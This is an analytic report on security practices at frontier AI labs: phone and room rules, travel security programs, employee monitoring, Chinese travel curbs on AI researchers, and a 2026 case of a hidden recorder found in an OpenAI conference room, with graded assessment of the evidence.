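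Meta's Superintelligence Lab, which works on the company's most advanced models, occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. This is the strictest physical separation the press has described at a large lab. The evidence is grade (d) and does not establish whether people who work in the building may keep their phones. The *Financial Times* cited one person familiar with each company's plans.

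### Phones in sensitive rooms

A phone in a meeting room has a microphone, a camera and its own connection to the outside. Even if its owner is loyal, an attacker who has installed spyware on the phone can switch on the microphone remotely. For this reason, phones are generally forbidden in rooms where US contractors handle classified information.

The most specific phone rule at an AI company applies to visitors. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, told job candidates to leave their phones in a Faraday cage before entering its offices. A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so a phone inside cannot use mobile or Wi-Fi networks. The phone can still record sound and send the recording later, so leaving it out of earshot protects a conversation at least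 as much as blocking its signal.

It makes sense to start with job candidates, who may work for a competitor and whose identities the company has had little time to check. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there. But a rule for candidates does not show that Safe Superintelligence's employees give up their phones, and one young company's practice is not a guide to what larger labs do.

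OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room in October 2026, but neither of two later accounts of its security mentions a phone rule. On November 2, the company announced that outside researchers would join a new "security sprint". In the previous sprint, a quarter of its product engineers had looked for weaknesses and fixed them. OpenAI also promised to more than quadruple its rewards for reports of critical software flaws. EconoTimes's account of these plans includes no change to meeting rooms or phones. The *Financial Times* account later that month covers meeting rooms, but Constantin's retelling of it doesn't date the new zones, which may predate the incident.

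OpenAI may have introduced a phone rule without announcing it. A phone ban alone would not have kept the hidden recorder out, because someone who hands in a phone at the door can still bring in a small recorder unless guards also search bags and clothing or sweep the room.

### Screens, whiteboards and strangers

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2026 on how AI labs teach staff to avoid espionage. According to The Korea Daily's account of that report, *Silicon Valley* (2026), workers at top labs must use privacy screens on public transit and wipe office whiteboards so that cleaning staff cannot read them. OpenAI's training also covers seduction by foreign agents, using old cases in which Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, and later tried both women and men.

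A privacy screen is a filter that makes a display look dark from the side. It stops the passenger in the next seat from reading a document, but someone directly behind the user can usually still read it. It also doesn't prevent people nearby from overhearing phone calls.

It is harder to tell how binding these instructions are. The Korea Daily uses the word "requiring" for the screens and whiteboards but doesn't name the labs that do so. Its article is a retelling, so its wording is weak evidence, and some of its details are loose. It gives the employee accused of planting the recorder a different surname and age than AsiaOne's story does. The German news agency dpa-AFX, in *Presse* (2026), describes the part about seduction as a warning to OpenAI's staff, which sounds more like advice.

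Whether a measure is a rule or just advice depends partly on what the employer can check. A security guard can see an unwiped whiteboard after hours, so a duty to wipe it is easy to enforce. OpenAI could fit privacy filters to its laptops before issuing them, but it would struggle to tell whether an employee had removed one on a train. Training about seduction is advice unless the company also requires staff to report suspicious approaches, and neither account mentions such a duty.

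Advice against wearing branded clothing can protect employees from spies or from violence, so a report that a lab gives this advice doesn't prove that it has a counterintelligence rule. The Korea Daily lists company-branded clothing among the things workers learn to watch out for, presumably because strangers can use a logo to identify whom to approach. But KnowTechie's *OpenAI locks down after alleged protester threat* describes an earlier occasion when OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to avoid branded clothing and take off their badges as they left the building. The company feared that someone who had been involved with the activist group Stop AI might attack employees.

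OpenAI's published list of misconduct is firmer evidence of what the company can enforce. It includes mishandling restricted data and disclosing confidential information without permission, but doesn't mention privacy screens or whiteboards. An employee who ignored the advice about screens might ordinarily face no consequences, but could be in breach if a stranger photographed a restricted document. OpenAI does act on its information rules. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that three employees had left by October 1, 2026, after the company found that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures.

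## Travel abroad

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been building travel security programs since about 2024. Their job postings give a fairly good picture of how these programs help employees who fall ill or get caught in a riot, but much less detail about how they protect what employees know or carry. Neither company appears to have said publicly whether staff need permission to go abroad or must leave their usual laptop at home. The strictest travel controls reported for AI researchers are in China, where the government imposes them partly to stop researchers from leaving for good.

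### The postings and their dates

The most detailed source is *Travel Security Manager*, OpenAI's late July 2026 posting for a job in Singapore. The manager will run travel security across Asia-Pacific and report to a global travel security manager.

The program itself is older. One job-board copy of OpenAI's posting for a *Corporate Security, International Travel and Event Security Manager* in London is dated July 19, with no year. OpenAI had stopped taking applications by March 2025, so the posting probably dates from July 2024. The person hired would be the "daily driver" of a global program for high-risk travel and would help expand it, which implies that the program already existed. This makes the posting stronger evidence than most.

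Anthropic's job posting for a *GSOC & Travel Security Program Manager* is probably from March 2024. A GSOC, or global security operations center, is a team that watches around the clock for threats to a company's offices and people. Only job-board copies of the posting seem to survive. One is dated March 1 with no year, and another, with a higher salary, was online by November 2024. The new manager would oversee the "build-out" of the center and implement the traveler programs, so presumably much of the work had not been done yet. The posting shows what Anthropic wanted in 2024, but it is poor evidence of what its travelers experience now.

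As job postings, all of these are grade (c) evidence.

### Before the trip

To run a travel program, a company must know which employees are traveling and where. Employees of large companies usually book through a corporate travel agency, which sends their flight and hotel bookings to tracking software. OpenAI's Singapore manager will use such software and must pay attention to the quality and privacy of the booking data and to who can access it. The data is often incomplete because a ticket bought on an airline's own website, or a weekend side trip, may never be entered in the system. Access matters because a spy could use an itinerary to find someone, and the next section covers a reported search for executives' Saudi travel plans.

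OpenAI's *Global Resilience Manager*, a job posting from about November 2025, includes improving a "travel ticketing system" among the duties. In corporate software, a ticket is usually a request that staff track until it is resolved, and the posting lists Jira, a request-tracking program, among the job's tools. Employees may therefore file a request with the security team before some trips. Such a system would be well suited to approving trips, but the team could also use it just to schedule briefings.

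Security staff then assess the risk. The resilience manager vets itineraries, and the Singapore manager carries out "high-risk travel reviews". This work produces written assessments, advice to travelers, and options for reducing the danger, which might include a different hotel, a hired driver or a later date. The manager will also "advise leaders on risk-based travel decisions". This suggests that when a trip is in doubt, a senior manager decides after hearing the security team's recommendation.

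OpenAI would like candidates to know ISO 31030, an international standard that gives guidance on managing travel risk. Each organization adapts the guidance to its own needs, so a lab that follows it could have strict or lenient rules about destinations.

Anthropic planned to sort trips by "travel security levels". Under such a system, a company normally assigns each destination a level and adds precautions as the level rises. The precautions Anthropic mentioned were tracking employees, monitoring threats and preparing for evacuation. It did not say how many levels there would be or which countries would fall into each. By mid-2026 it was also hiring an intelligence specialist whose duties would include writing travel risk guidance. Anthropic says in *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* that this work will shape decisions about where and how the company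 travels.

Anthropic's 2024 posting includes a duty to develop "mandatory pre-travel security and safety orientation programs" suited to the risks of each destination. Because the orientation was to be mandatory, this is the closest any of the postings comes to a binding rule for travelers. But Anthropic was still hiring someone to create the programs, so the posting shows that it planned such a requirement, not that one was in force. It is also unclear whether the requirement would have covered every foreign trip or only the riskier ones.

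OpenAI also briefs travelers but does not call the briefings compulsory. Its 2025 posting for a Corporate Security Manager in New York mentions them only for high-risk travel. It is not known what either company tells travelers about espionage. OpenAI reportedly trains its staff on seduction by foreign agents, but the press accounts do not connect this training with travel.

### During and after the trip

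OpenAI's travel team monitors employees' trips and watches for political unrest, disease, extreme weather and transport problems. The Singapore manager is also responsible for "traveler accountability", which in this field normally means establishing where every traveler is and whether they are safe. After an earthquake in Tokyo, for example, the team would find everyone with a booking there, message them and follow up with those who did not answer.

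Anthropic's 2024 posting mentions "personnel tracking" and, for international travelers, "personalized tracking/response capabilities". Neither company discloses how closely it tracks employees. Travel bookings show only that an employee should be in a certain city that week, whereas a phone app can report an exact position. The app is more useful in a kidnapping, but it creates a detailed record of employees' movements that the employer must protect.

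OpenAI's resilience manager leads the response to travel problems, including medical emergencies, civil unrest and airspace closures. The manager may spend up to half of their working time traveling, partly to support travelers and events in person. The company hires outside firms for medical help and secure transport. Anthropic also planned to contract a provider that travelers could call at any hour.

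Anthropic's written rules for such emergencies were still incomplete in the summer of 2026. Its job posting *GSOC Response & Policy Program Specialist* (2026), published in August, is for someone who will write the operations center's plan and policy, including a severity scale and instructions for each type of incident, whether "on site, off site, and during travel". Anthropic values experience of building such a center from "an undocumented state", which suggests that its own center did not yet have a complete set of written rules. Travelers may still have had help, but some of what was planned in 2024 may not have been in place two years later.

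EMARKETER's *Immigration policy enters the workplace*, citing Business Insider, reports that OpenAI offers up to $15,000 to employees whom the Department of Homeland Security detains or subjects to long inspections at the US border. The money can pay for lawyers, travel, meals and lodging, and the employee also gets faster access to immigration counsel. US border officers can search phones and laptops, but the account doesn't cover what an employee should do if an officer asks to see a company device.

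The last stage is follow-up. OpenAI's manager will run "after-action reviews" and learn from incidents, and a May 2026 Anthropic posting on executive protection includes post-mortems in plans for domestic and international travel. Both practices improve the program, but neither company mentions asking returning employees whether a stranger showed unusual interest in their work, which would be a basic step for a company worried about recruitment by foreign intelligence services.

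### Traveler safety and company secrets

Most of this concerns people's safety. OpenAI's Singapore posting lists Information Security as just one of nine internal teams the manager will work with, and the duties do not mention laptops, phones or espionage. A duty to protect company hardware from theft, loss or damage appears only in a standard legal notice about background checks, which OpenAI also attaches to other job postings.

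Safety and secrecy can call for different decisions about the same trip. A safety team may have few concerns about a city with little crime and excellent hospitals, even if the local intelligence service regularly searches hotel rooms. A traveler to a country with dangerous roads and no capable spy agency may need a driver but can keep their usual laptop. "High-risk travel" in OpenAI's postings therefore doesn't necessarily mean travel to what this report calls a high-risk destination.

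A safety team owes roughly the same care to a salesperson and a researcher on the same flight, but a team protecting secrets would worry much more about the researcher, especially one who knows an unpublished training method. Executives raise both concerns because they are physical targets and well informed. Anthropic's *Head of Protective Services* role includes risk assessments for executive travel, but an assessment designed for a chief executive with bodyguards is little evidence of the rules for an engineer attending a conference.

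Parts of a safety program still help protect secrets. A lab that receives booking data can brief a researcher about elicitation before a conference and notice when someone is about to enter a country with an aggressive intelligence service. It is harder to establish whether the labs use their programs this way, but four pieces of evidence suggest that Anthropic at least connects travel safety with protecting secrets.

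The most direct mention of espionage is in Anthropic's event security posting, which lists "industrial espionage threats" among the things to assess before an event. The same employee manages travel risk for attendees and leads their security briefings. An offsite meeting gathers many knowledgeable people in a hotel that the company doesn't control, so it makes sense that espionage comes up here rather than in the general travel posting.

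Anthropic's intelligence specialist will write travel guidance and track insider risk and "nation-state targeting of the AI sector". The specialist should therefore know which governments are interested in AI companies, though the job posting does not require the travel guidance to include this information.

Anthropic's August 2026 posting for an engineer to secure laptops and phones is the only one that links travel to devices. It lists mobile security experience as a preferred qualification, covering both company-managed and employee-owned phones and including the protection of people and devices in "higher-risk settings such as international travel". A preferred qualification is weak evidence of a practice, but this one shows that someone on the device team was thinking about travel.

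Anthropic's April 2026 job posting for *Head of Resilience Operations, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security* describes a department that handles travel security, investigations and insider risk. The posting does not establish that these teams share information, but if they do, investigators could compare a suspicious download with the employee's travel plans. Employees who file an itinerary for their own safety might object to that use of it.

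Job titles can mislead because "Corporate Security" refers to different work at each company. At OpenAI, that team protects people, offices and events, while at Anthropic it secures laptops, phones and accounts. A rule about loaner devices would need both kinds of team at either company, one to know about the trip and the other to prepare the device. If OpenAI has such a rule, Information Security probably runs it, which would explain why the travel manager's duties don't include devices.

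### What the postings leave open

For someone judging whether a lab's travel rules are adequate, the most important questions are still unanswered.

| Question | Closest public evidence | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Can the lab refuse a trip? | OpenAI's travel manager advises leaders on travel decisions (c) | The leaders may be able to say no, but OpenAI mentions no refusals |
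| Do private trips count? | OpenAI's New York posting covers security during "company-sponsored travel" (c) | A separate policy could cover holidays |
| Which countries are high-risk destinations? | Anthropic planned to sort trips by security level (c) | It named no countries |
| Must travelers take a loaner device? | Anthropic prefers engineers with experience of protecting devices abroad (c) | The work could involve loaners, stricter settings or just advice |
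| Does the lab check devices on return? | None (e) | The follow-up in the postings concerns incidents and the program itself |

A brief search found no accounts by former employees or journalists that answer any of these questions for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. This is weak evidence that none exist, since a longer search might find a former employee who has described a refused trip or a borrowed laptop. The search did not cover Meta or Microsoft by name, so it supports no conclusion about them.

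The job postings don't list restricted countries, but this is only weak evidence that the labs have no such restrictions, because companies write postings to attract candidates and a list would be out of place. OpenAI's interest in candidates who know East Asia may reflect worry about Chinese intelligence, or only the need to provide ordinary travel support for its staff and customers in Japan and South Korea.

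Whether a lab can refuse trips matters because advice alone cannot stop an employee who ignores it. Level 4 of RAND's scale requires approval for international travel, so a review that always ends in a briefing would not meet it. If OpenAI's leaders can refuse trips and sometimes do, the company may already be close to level 4.

Private trips are probably the largest potential gap in travel rules. A researcher who visits relatives in a high-risk destination knows as much as one who goes there for a conference, and often carries the same phone. The trip may also last longer and get less attention from the employer, because the company's travel agency did not book it. But a rule that covers family visits is much more intrusive than one for business trips, and it would burden employees with relatives in the listed countries the most. A lab could make the rule less intrusive by requiring employees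 only to report such trips and leave work devices at home, without having to ask permission.

Labs can provide some protection for devices without a travel rule. A lab's login system can refuse connections from certain countries, or allow a traveler to read email but not open code. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, which should prevent a laptop in a foreign hotel from carrying them out directly. Files and notes already stored on the laptop are still exposed to anyone who gets into it. Loaner devices are designed to solve this problem. A later section covers the rules that some universities and US defense contractors have published for them.

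### Chinese controls on AI researchers

The reported controls in China are much more explicit about permission, though they began as warnings. In early 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province were telling leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that there was no official ban. The officials reportedly feared that travelers might reveal how far Chinese AI had progressed, or that the US might detain them as leverage in negotiations.

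Around the same time, staff at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly began surrendering their passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates this to March 2026, but it happened shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, so the correct date is March 2025. According to the article, the formal reason for such requests is that the researchers may have access to state or commercial secrets. The article adds that the requests are sometimes presented as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, with little practical difference.

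In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported a broader system, in which government agencies had begun to require approval before selected people at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek could travel overseas. Its sources asked not to be named. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that officials chose people for their importance to China's AI ambitions, not simply for their employer or rank. Previously, some engineers had to report their travel plans but were still free to go.

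The Next Web's account of the same Bloomberg report says that top researchers at several companies hand their passports to their employers. Tom's Hardware mentions only the approval requirement. The passport claim is therefore less certain for other companies than for DeepSeek, where it was reported separately a year earlier.

By September 2026, the approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of certain executives in AI and chipmaking, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a second Bloomberg report. According to the summary, the rule was not a complete ban on travel, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list.

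The family rule makes more sense as a way to keep talent at home than as protection against spies. A researcher's child has no technical secrets to reveal, but a researcher whose family is still in China is less likely to accept a job abroad. Bloomberg's reporting supports this reading. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, links Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese roots, for about $2 billion to the officials' concern about losing both technology and talent. China later made Meta undo the deal. Meta had also been offering some researchers $100 million bonuses, according to Tom's Hardware.

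The two aims are hard to separate because a researcher who emigrates takes valuable knowledge without stealing a file. US labs have the same problem when staff leave for a competitor, but a travel rule would not prevent it, since the competitor may be in the same city. US labs also cannot stop anyone at the border. They can only refuse to pay for a trip, withhold equipment, cut off access or dismiss an employee who breaks the rules, and these measures do not restrain an employee who resigns. Chinese practice is therefore a poor guide to what a strict travel policy at a US lab would look like.

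heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the restrictions could cause China to lose talent rather than retain it. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese researchers abroad may decide not to return, and that ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before they are important enough for the list.

A separate set of exit rules took effect on September 15, 2026. These rules are published law, whereas the approval system is known mainly from anonymous sources. They allow the authorities to bar citizens from leaving if the citizens have broken export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the immigration agency as denying that the regulation adds controls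 on ordinary citizens. A professor at a Chinese police university told the newspaper that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger, so normal business trips and academic exchanges are not affected.

Critics see more room for discretion in the rules. The Express Tribune's *China's new tech, national security exit rules take effect* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes a Taiwanese official saying the rules "legalise" border practices that previously had no legal basis. The consultancy Trivium, quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), called the rules another sign of how seriously China takes the transfer of technical knowledge. The official defense of the regulation also does not explain the reported approval system, because that system applies to people who have not been accused of a violation.

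China's new exit rules could affect US labs that employ Chinese citizens. Someone who returns to China after committing illegal acts abroad that harm its national security or interests can be barred from leaving for six months to three years. If the authorities decided that working for an American AI company was such an act, an employee who went home to see family might be unable to leave. No such case appears in accounts of the new rules, but a careful travel team would mention the possibility in a briefing. The team would first need to know about the trip, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether employees must report private travel.

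## Monitoring, breaches and whether the rules are followed

A lab can enforce some of its rules automatically. For example, its login system can block an employee from opening company email on an unapproved laptop and record the attempt. Other breaches, such as a large download the night before a resignation, leave traces that someone has to look for. Careless conversations in restaurants are hard to detect because they leave no trace. Private travel is also hard to check, because the lab learns about a trip only if the employee mentions it or a work device connects from abroad.

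No frontier lab appears to publish how many violations it finds. Outsiders have to rely on an old privacy notice, some job descriptions, a pending criminal case and accounts from people who have worked at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI may record

In a privacy notice for staff and job applicants dated October 4, 2023, OpenAI (2023) listed the personal data it collects. The monitoring data includes security camera footage, records of who logs in to systems and enters buildings, recordings of calls or meetings, and "keystroke, download and print records". The notice also mentions logs of phone calls, instant messages, email and internet use.

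These records could reveal many kinds of device-rule breaches. Download and print records can show an employee taking documents from company systems, and keystroke records can include text typed into a private website. But companies tend to write such notices broadly enough to cover anything they might later want to collect. This one refers to childcare vouchers and "unspent convictions", both British terms, which suggests that OpenAI adapted a standard template. Although the notice is good evidence that OpenAI reserved the right to keep keystroke records, it is weak evidence that the company logged everyone's typing.

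OpenAI said that staff generally did not look at this kind of data routinely. They might when investigating a possible violation of company policy, including the travel expense rules, or more often as part of an email surveillance program where the law allowed one. In 2023, the records were therefore mainly useful for reconstructing events after someone had become suspicious, and even a complete record of an employee's activity could have gone unread if the employee aroused no suspicion.

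The notice also covers holiday dates and requests for leave, including parental leave. OpenAI would know from these when an employee was away, but not necessarily where. The company has changed a lot since 2023, and its monitoring may now be much stricter.

### Software that looks for unusual behavior

Nobody at a large company can read all the logs, so some employers use software to pick out entries to review. Google has used a system called Facade for this since 2018. Alex Kantchelian and other Google engineers described it in a 2024 paper.

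Facade examines records of employees opening documents, querying databases and using internal services. It compares each action with its context, such as what the employee has done before and which colleagues normally use the same document. An engineer who opens a design file that the rest of the team uses gets a low score, but gets a higher one for opening a file that only the legal department uses. If the score is high enough, a human investigator reviews the activity.

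Google had too few real cases of insider theft to train such a system on them. The engineers instead used ordinary activity and created mismatches by pairing one employee's action with another's context. By learning to tell the real pairs from the false ones, the model learned to recognize when an action does not suit the person performing it.

The engineers reported a false alarm rate below 0.01% for detecting attackers, and as low as 0.0003% for single suspicious actions. The rate has to be this low because almost everything employees do is innocent. If 5,000 employees each opened 50 documents a day, a 1% rate would produce 2,500 false alarms daily, far more than a security team could investigate. At 0.0003%, there would be fewer than one a day. The false alarm rate does not measure how many attackers the system misses.

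This kind of software has the most trouble detecting people who steal material they normally work on. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice announced an indictment accusing a Google engineer of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese companies. According to the indictment, the uploads began in May 2022 and continued for about a year. Facade was already in use at the time. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at a Google building while he was in China, to make him appear to be at work. A travel check based on badge records would have missed the trip.

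The Facade paper is grade (a) evidence about Google as a whole. Google DeepMind probably benefits from the detection software, but the paper does not establish which of the division's systems the software covers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing comparable about their own detection software.

### Insider-risk staff

Anthropic has been hiring people to investigate its own employees. The job listing *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence* describes a role leading investigations from start to finish, using technical analysis and "sensitive interviews". The investigator also develops indicators of insider risk and helps train staff. The listing is an AI-generated summary on an effective altruism website, so its exact wording is weak evidence. This grade (c) evidence suggests that Anthropic has an investigation program or is building one, but doesn't show how many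 cases the program handles.

According to Constantin, Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff, and it told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In 2025, it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board. These appointments show that both companies can get expert advice, but advisers and board members do not carry out routine monitoring, such as reviewing download logs.

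Anthropic described part of the concern in its stock market filing. The company wrote that people using false identities had targeted it with job applications and that it expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Companies list many remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning does not establish that anyone at Anthropic has been pressured. The statement about false identities is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, and a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. Anthropic did not say how many such people applied or whether any were hired.

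Device rules offer little protection against an impostor who is hired. The company would issue a managed laptop and a security key, and device trust checks would not flag the impostor's logins because they would come from an approved device and a valid account. The company therefore has to verify a person's identity before handing over the laptop. A genuine employee who is pressured into helping an attacker poses a similar problem, since that employee's access is legitimate. Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment excludes such employees if their jobs include access to model weights.

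### The recorder in the conference room

The most detailed public record of an alleged breach at a frontier lab comes from the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors' account has not been tested at trial.

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. It was attached to the television's USB port and hidden in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded it had been there since about September 28. Meetings in the room often dealt with unpublished research, product plans and the company's work with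 governments.

The room had no camera at the time, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story. Other cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then added a camera inside, which allegedly recorded him entering on October 5 and checking behind the television. OpenAI had found the first recorder five days earlier, so this footage cannot show him planting it. Also on October 5, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

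Prosecutors also cite Alfozan's searches at work. He allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms and calendars. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers. Employees look up meeting rooms every day, and an engineer with professional contacts in Saudi Arabia could have an innocent interest in such visits, but the recorder makes the searches look more suspicious.

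Federal agents arrested Alfozan on October 9. He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul for October 12, according to a court filing cited in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026). Prosecutors later said he was due to start parental leave there and had no set return date, according to *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (ABC News, 2026). They said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative, and he had replied that he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested. Investigators also found a note titled "Riyadh tasks", last edited on September 13, which included finding an apartment.

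Much of this would also fit a plan to move home and change jobs. It is stronger evidence that Alfozan might not return for trial than that he was collecting secrets for someone else.

### The charge and the defense

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, an offense that carries a sentence of up to five years. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, though they said he could face more serious charges. FBI Director Kash Patel connected the case to protecting American superintelligence technology and called that work one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities.

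In mid-October, Constantin noted that prosecutors had not alleged that a foreign government directed him, and that no public information showed what the device had captured. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, but that statement does not cover conversations in the room.

Combs (2026), in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, reported an early comment by Alfozan's lawyer that was more about his character than the charge. The defense gave a more substantial answer in November, in a motion for his release. Alfozan had been in jail since his arrest, and on October 19 Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had ordered him held without bail because of a "significant" risk that he would not appear in court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*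 (2026). The defense argued in the motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrongly assuming the investigation had ended, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relies on CNBC's reporting.

On November 24, Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, while 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, says he saw no imminent risk of flight. The summary also says that Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, and that his trial will begin in January 2027. The bail decision does not establish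 whether Alfozan planted the recorder.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, still gave him a reason to leave, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. A judge was due to hear the request on December 3.

### Which rules could have mattered

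If the allegations are true, the usual device and travel rules would have done little to prevent the recording. Controls on rooms and internal information were more relevant.

| Rule or control | Could it have mattered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Application allowlisting and device trust | Hardly | The recorder was plugged into a television, not a company laptop |
| A lock that admits only people with permission | Yes | Alfozan allegedly had no authority to enter the room |
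| Regular inspection of rooms and their equipment | Yes | It could shorten the time a recorder goes unnoticed |
| Limits on what the internal AI tool reveals | Yes | Most engineers don't need to know about executives' travel |
| Approval for business trips | No | The alleged recording took place in San Francisco, and the flight was for parental leave |
| A duty to report private trips | Slightly | It could have told OpenAI about the one-way ticket before the arrest |
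| A loaner device for the trip | Slightly | It would protect files on a work laptop, but not a recording kept elsewhere |

The internal AI tool deserves the most attention because other labs are likely to have similar ones. An employee who wanted an executive's itinerary once had to know where to find it or ask a colleague, who might wonder why. An AI tool that can search all of a company's documents makes both unnecessary. If it also ignores the documents' access rules, it can reveal information from files the employee could not open directly. It is unclear from public accounts whether OpenAI's tool ignored access rules or the documents were already open to most staff. In either case, OpenAI could restrict access to executives' travel plans without slowing research.

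The same tool can help investigators because it records what employees ask. Software like Facade could flag an engineer's questions about executives' meetings as unusual for the job, though it would also flag some harmless questions. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anyone at OpenAI noticed the questions before finding the recorder.

A duty to report private trips would have been easy to evade, because a dishonest employee could leave out the destination or invent a return date. Even an honest report would have proved little, as many parents take their families to see relatives during parental leave. It would mainly have given one more fact to investigators who already suspected the employee.

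OpenAI staff found the recorder about two days after someone installed it, and the company says it used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and who had planted it. But an unauthorized person had apparently entered a room where executives discussed confidential plans, and the room had no camera. It is also unclear whether staff found the recorder through a routine inspection, which OpenAI could repeat, or by luck.

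In *Espionage Comes For AI*, Bhutia calls this the first publicly recorded case of someone being caught spying inside a prominent AI company, but treats the allegations as established fact. Bhutia also cites Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who said on a podcast that he was "90 percent" certain China has spies inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Coxon may have good reasons for this estimate, but the article doesn't include any. Public cases are weak evidence of how many spies there are, because successful spies would not appear in court records.

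### Warnings from inside OpenAI

The recorder did not surprise some former OpenAI employees, according to the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne in November 2026. Its five unnamed sources said that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's top leaders and board, arguing that foreign governments and other outsiders could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. Some left those conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors such as Google and Anthropic than about security.

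The sources' examples mainly concerned how much code and research was visible to staff on internal systems. They did not describe employees breaking a ban on personal laptops or ignoring a travel rule. Their account is therefore evidence that OpenAI's rules were too loose, but it doesn't establish how well staff followed them.

OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann replied that the company is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said recent actions showed the security program "doing its job". The quick discovery of the recorder partly supports her claim. But in the reply as reported, she did not say whether leaders had received the earlier warnings or what they had done about them. Those warnings began before late 2022, so the program could have been weak then even if it works well now.

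The story also contains evidence of a change at OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, has taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. One unnamed source said that in August 2026 he moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. That figure matches the quarter of "product engineers" in OpenAI's own account of its previous security sprint, which probably describes the same reassignment in slightly different terms. Without that match, a single unnamed source would be weak support for such a specific figure.

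The move came before the recorder was found, so OpenAI was not simply reacting to that embarrassment. It is less clear how long the engineers will stay. A sprint can fix many known weaknesses, but someone still has to review exceptions and investigate alerts after most engineers return to their products.

OpenAI acts on some breaches, as the three researchers' departures over mishandled information showed. But outsiders can't estimate how well staff comply because they don't know how many other violations the company missed or excused.

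### Speed and security

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, argued in a post on X that competition prevents AI leaders from putting security first. He wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, even from the country's greatest adversaries. His view is easier to assess than an anonymous one because he is a named former insider, but he left four months before the reported reassignment of engineers.

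His argument depends on security slowing research down. Under strict access rules, researchers see less of each other's work, and approval queues delay experiments. If two labs are closely matched, the one that accepts these delays alone may fall behind. The slowdown is immediate, while a theft may never happen or never be discovered. Each lab would then choose weaker security than it would if its competitors had to follow the same rules.

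Competition also gives labs a reason to protect themselves, since a stolen training method can help a rival catch up. This motive is strongest when the likely thief is a direct competitor. If a foreign government steals the method, much of the harm may fall on the public, while the lab keeps its lead over the company it worries about most. So DePue's argument is more convincing for state espionage than for theft by another Silicon Valley company.

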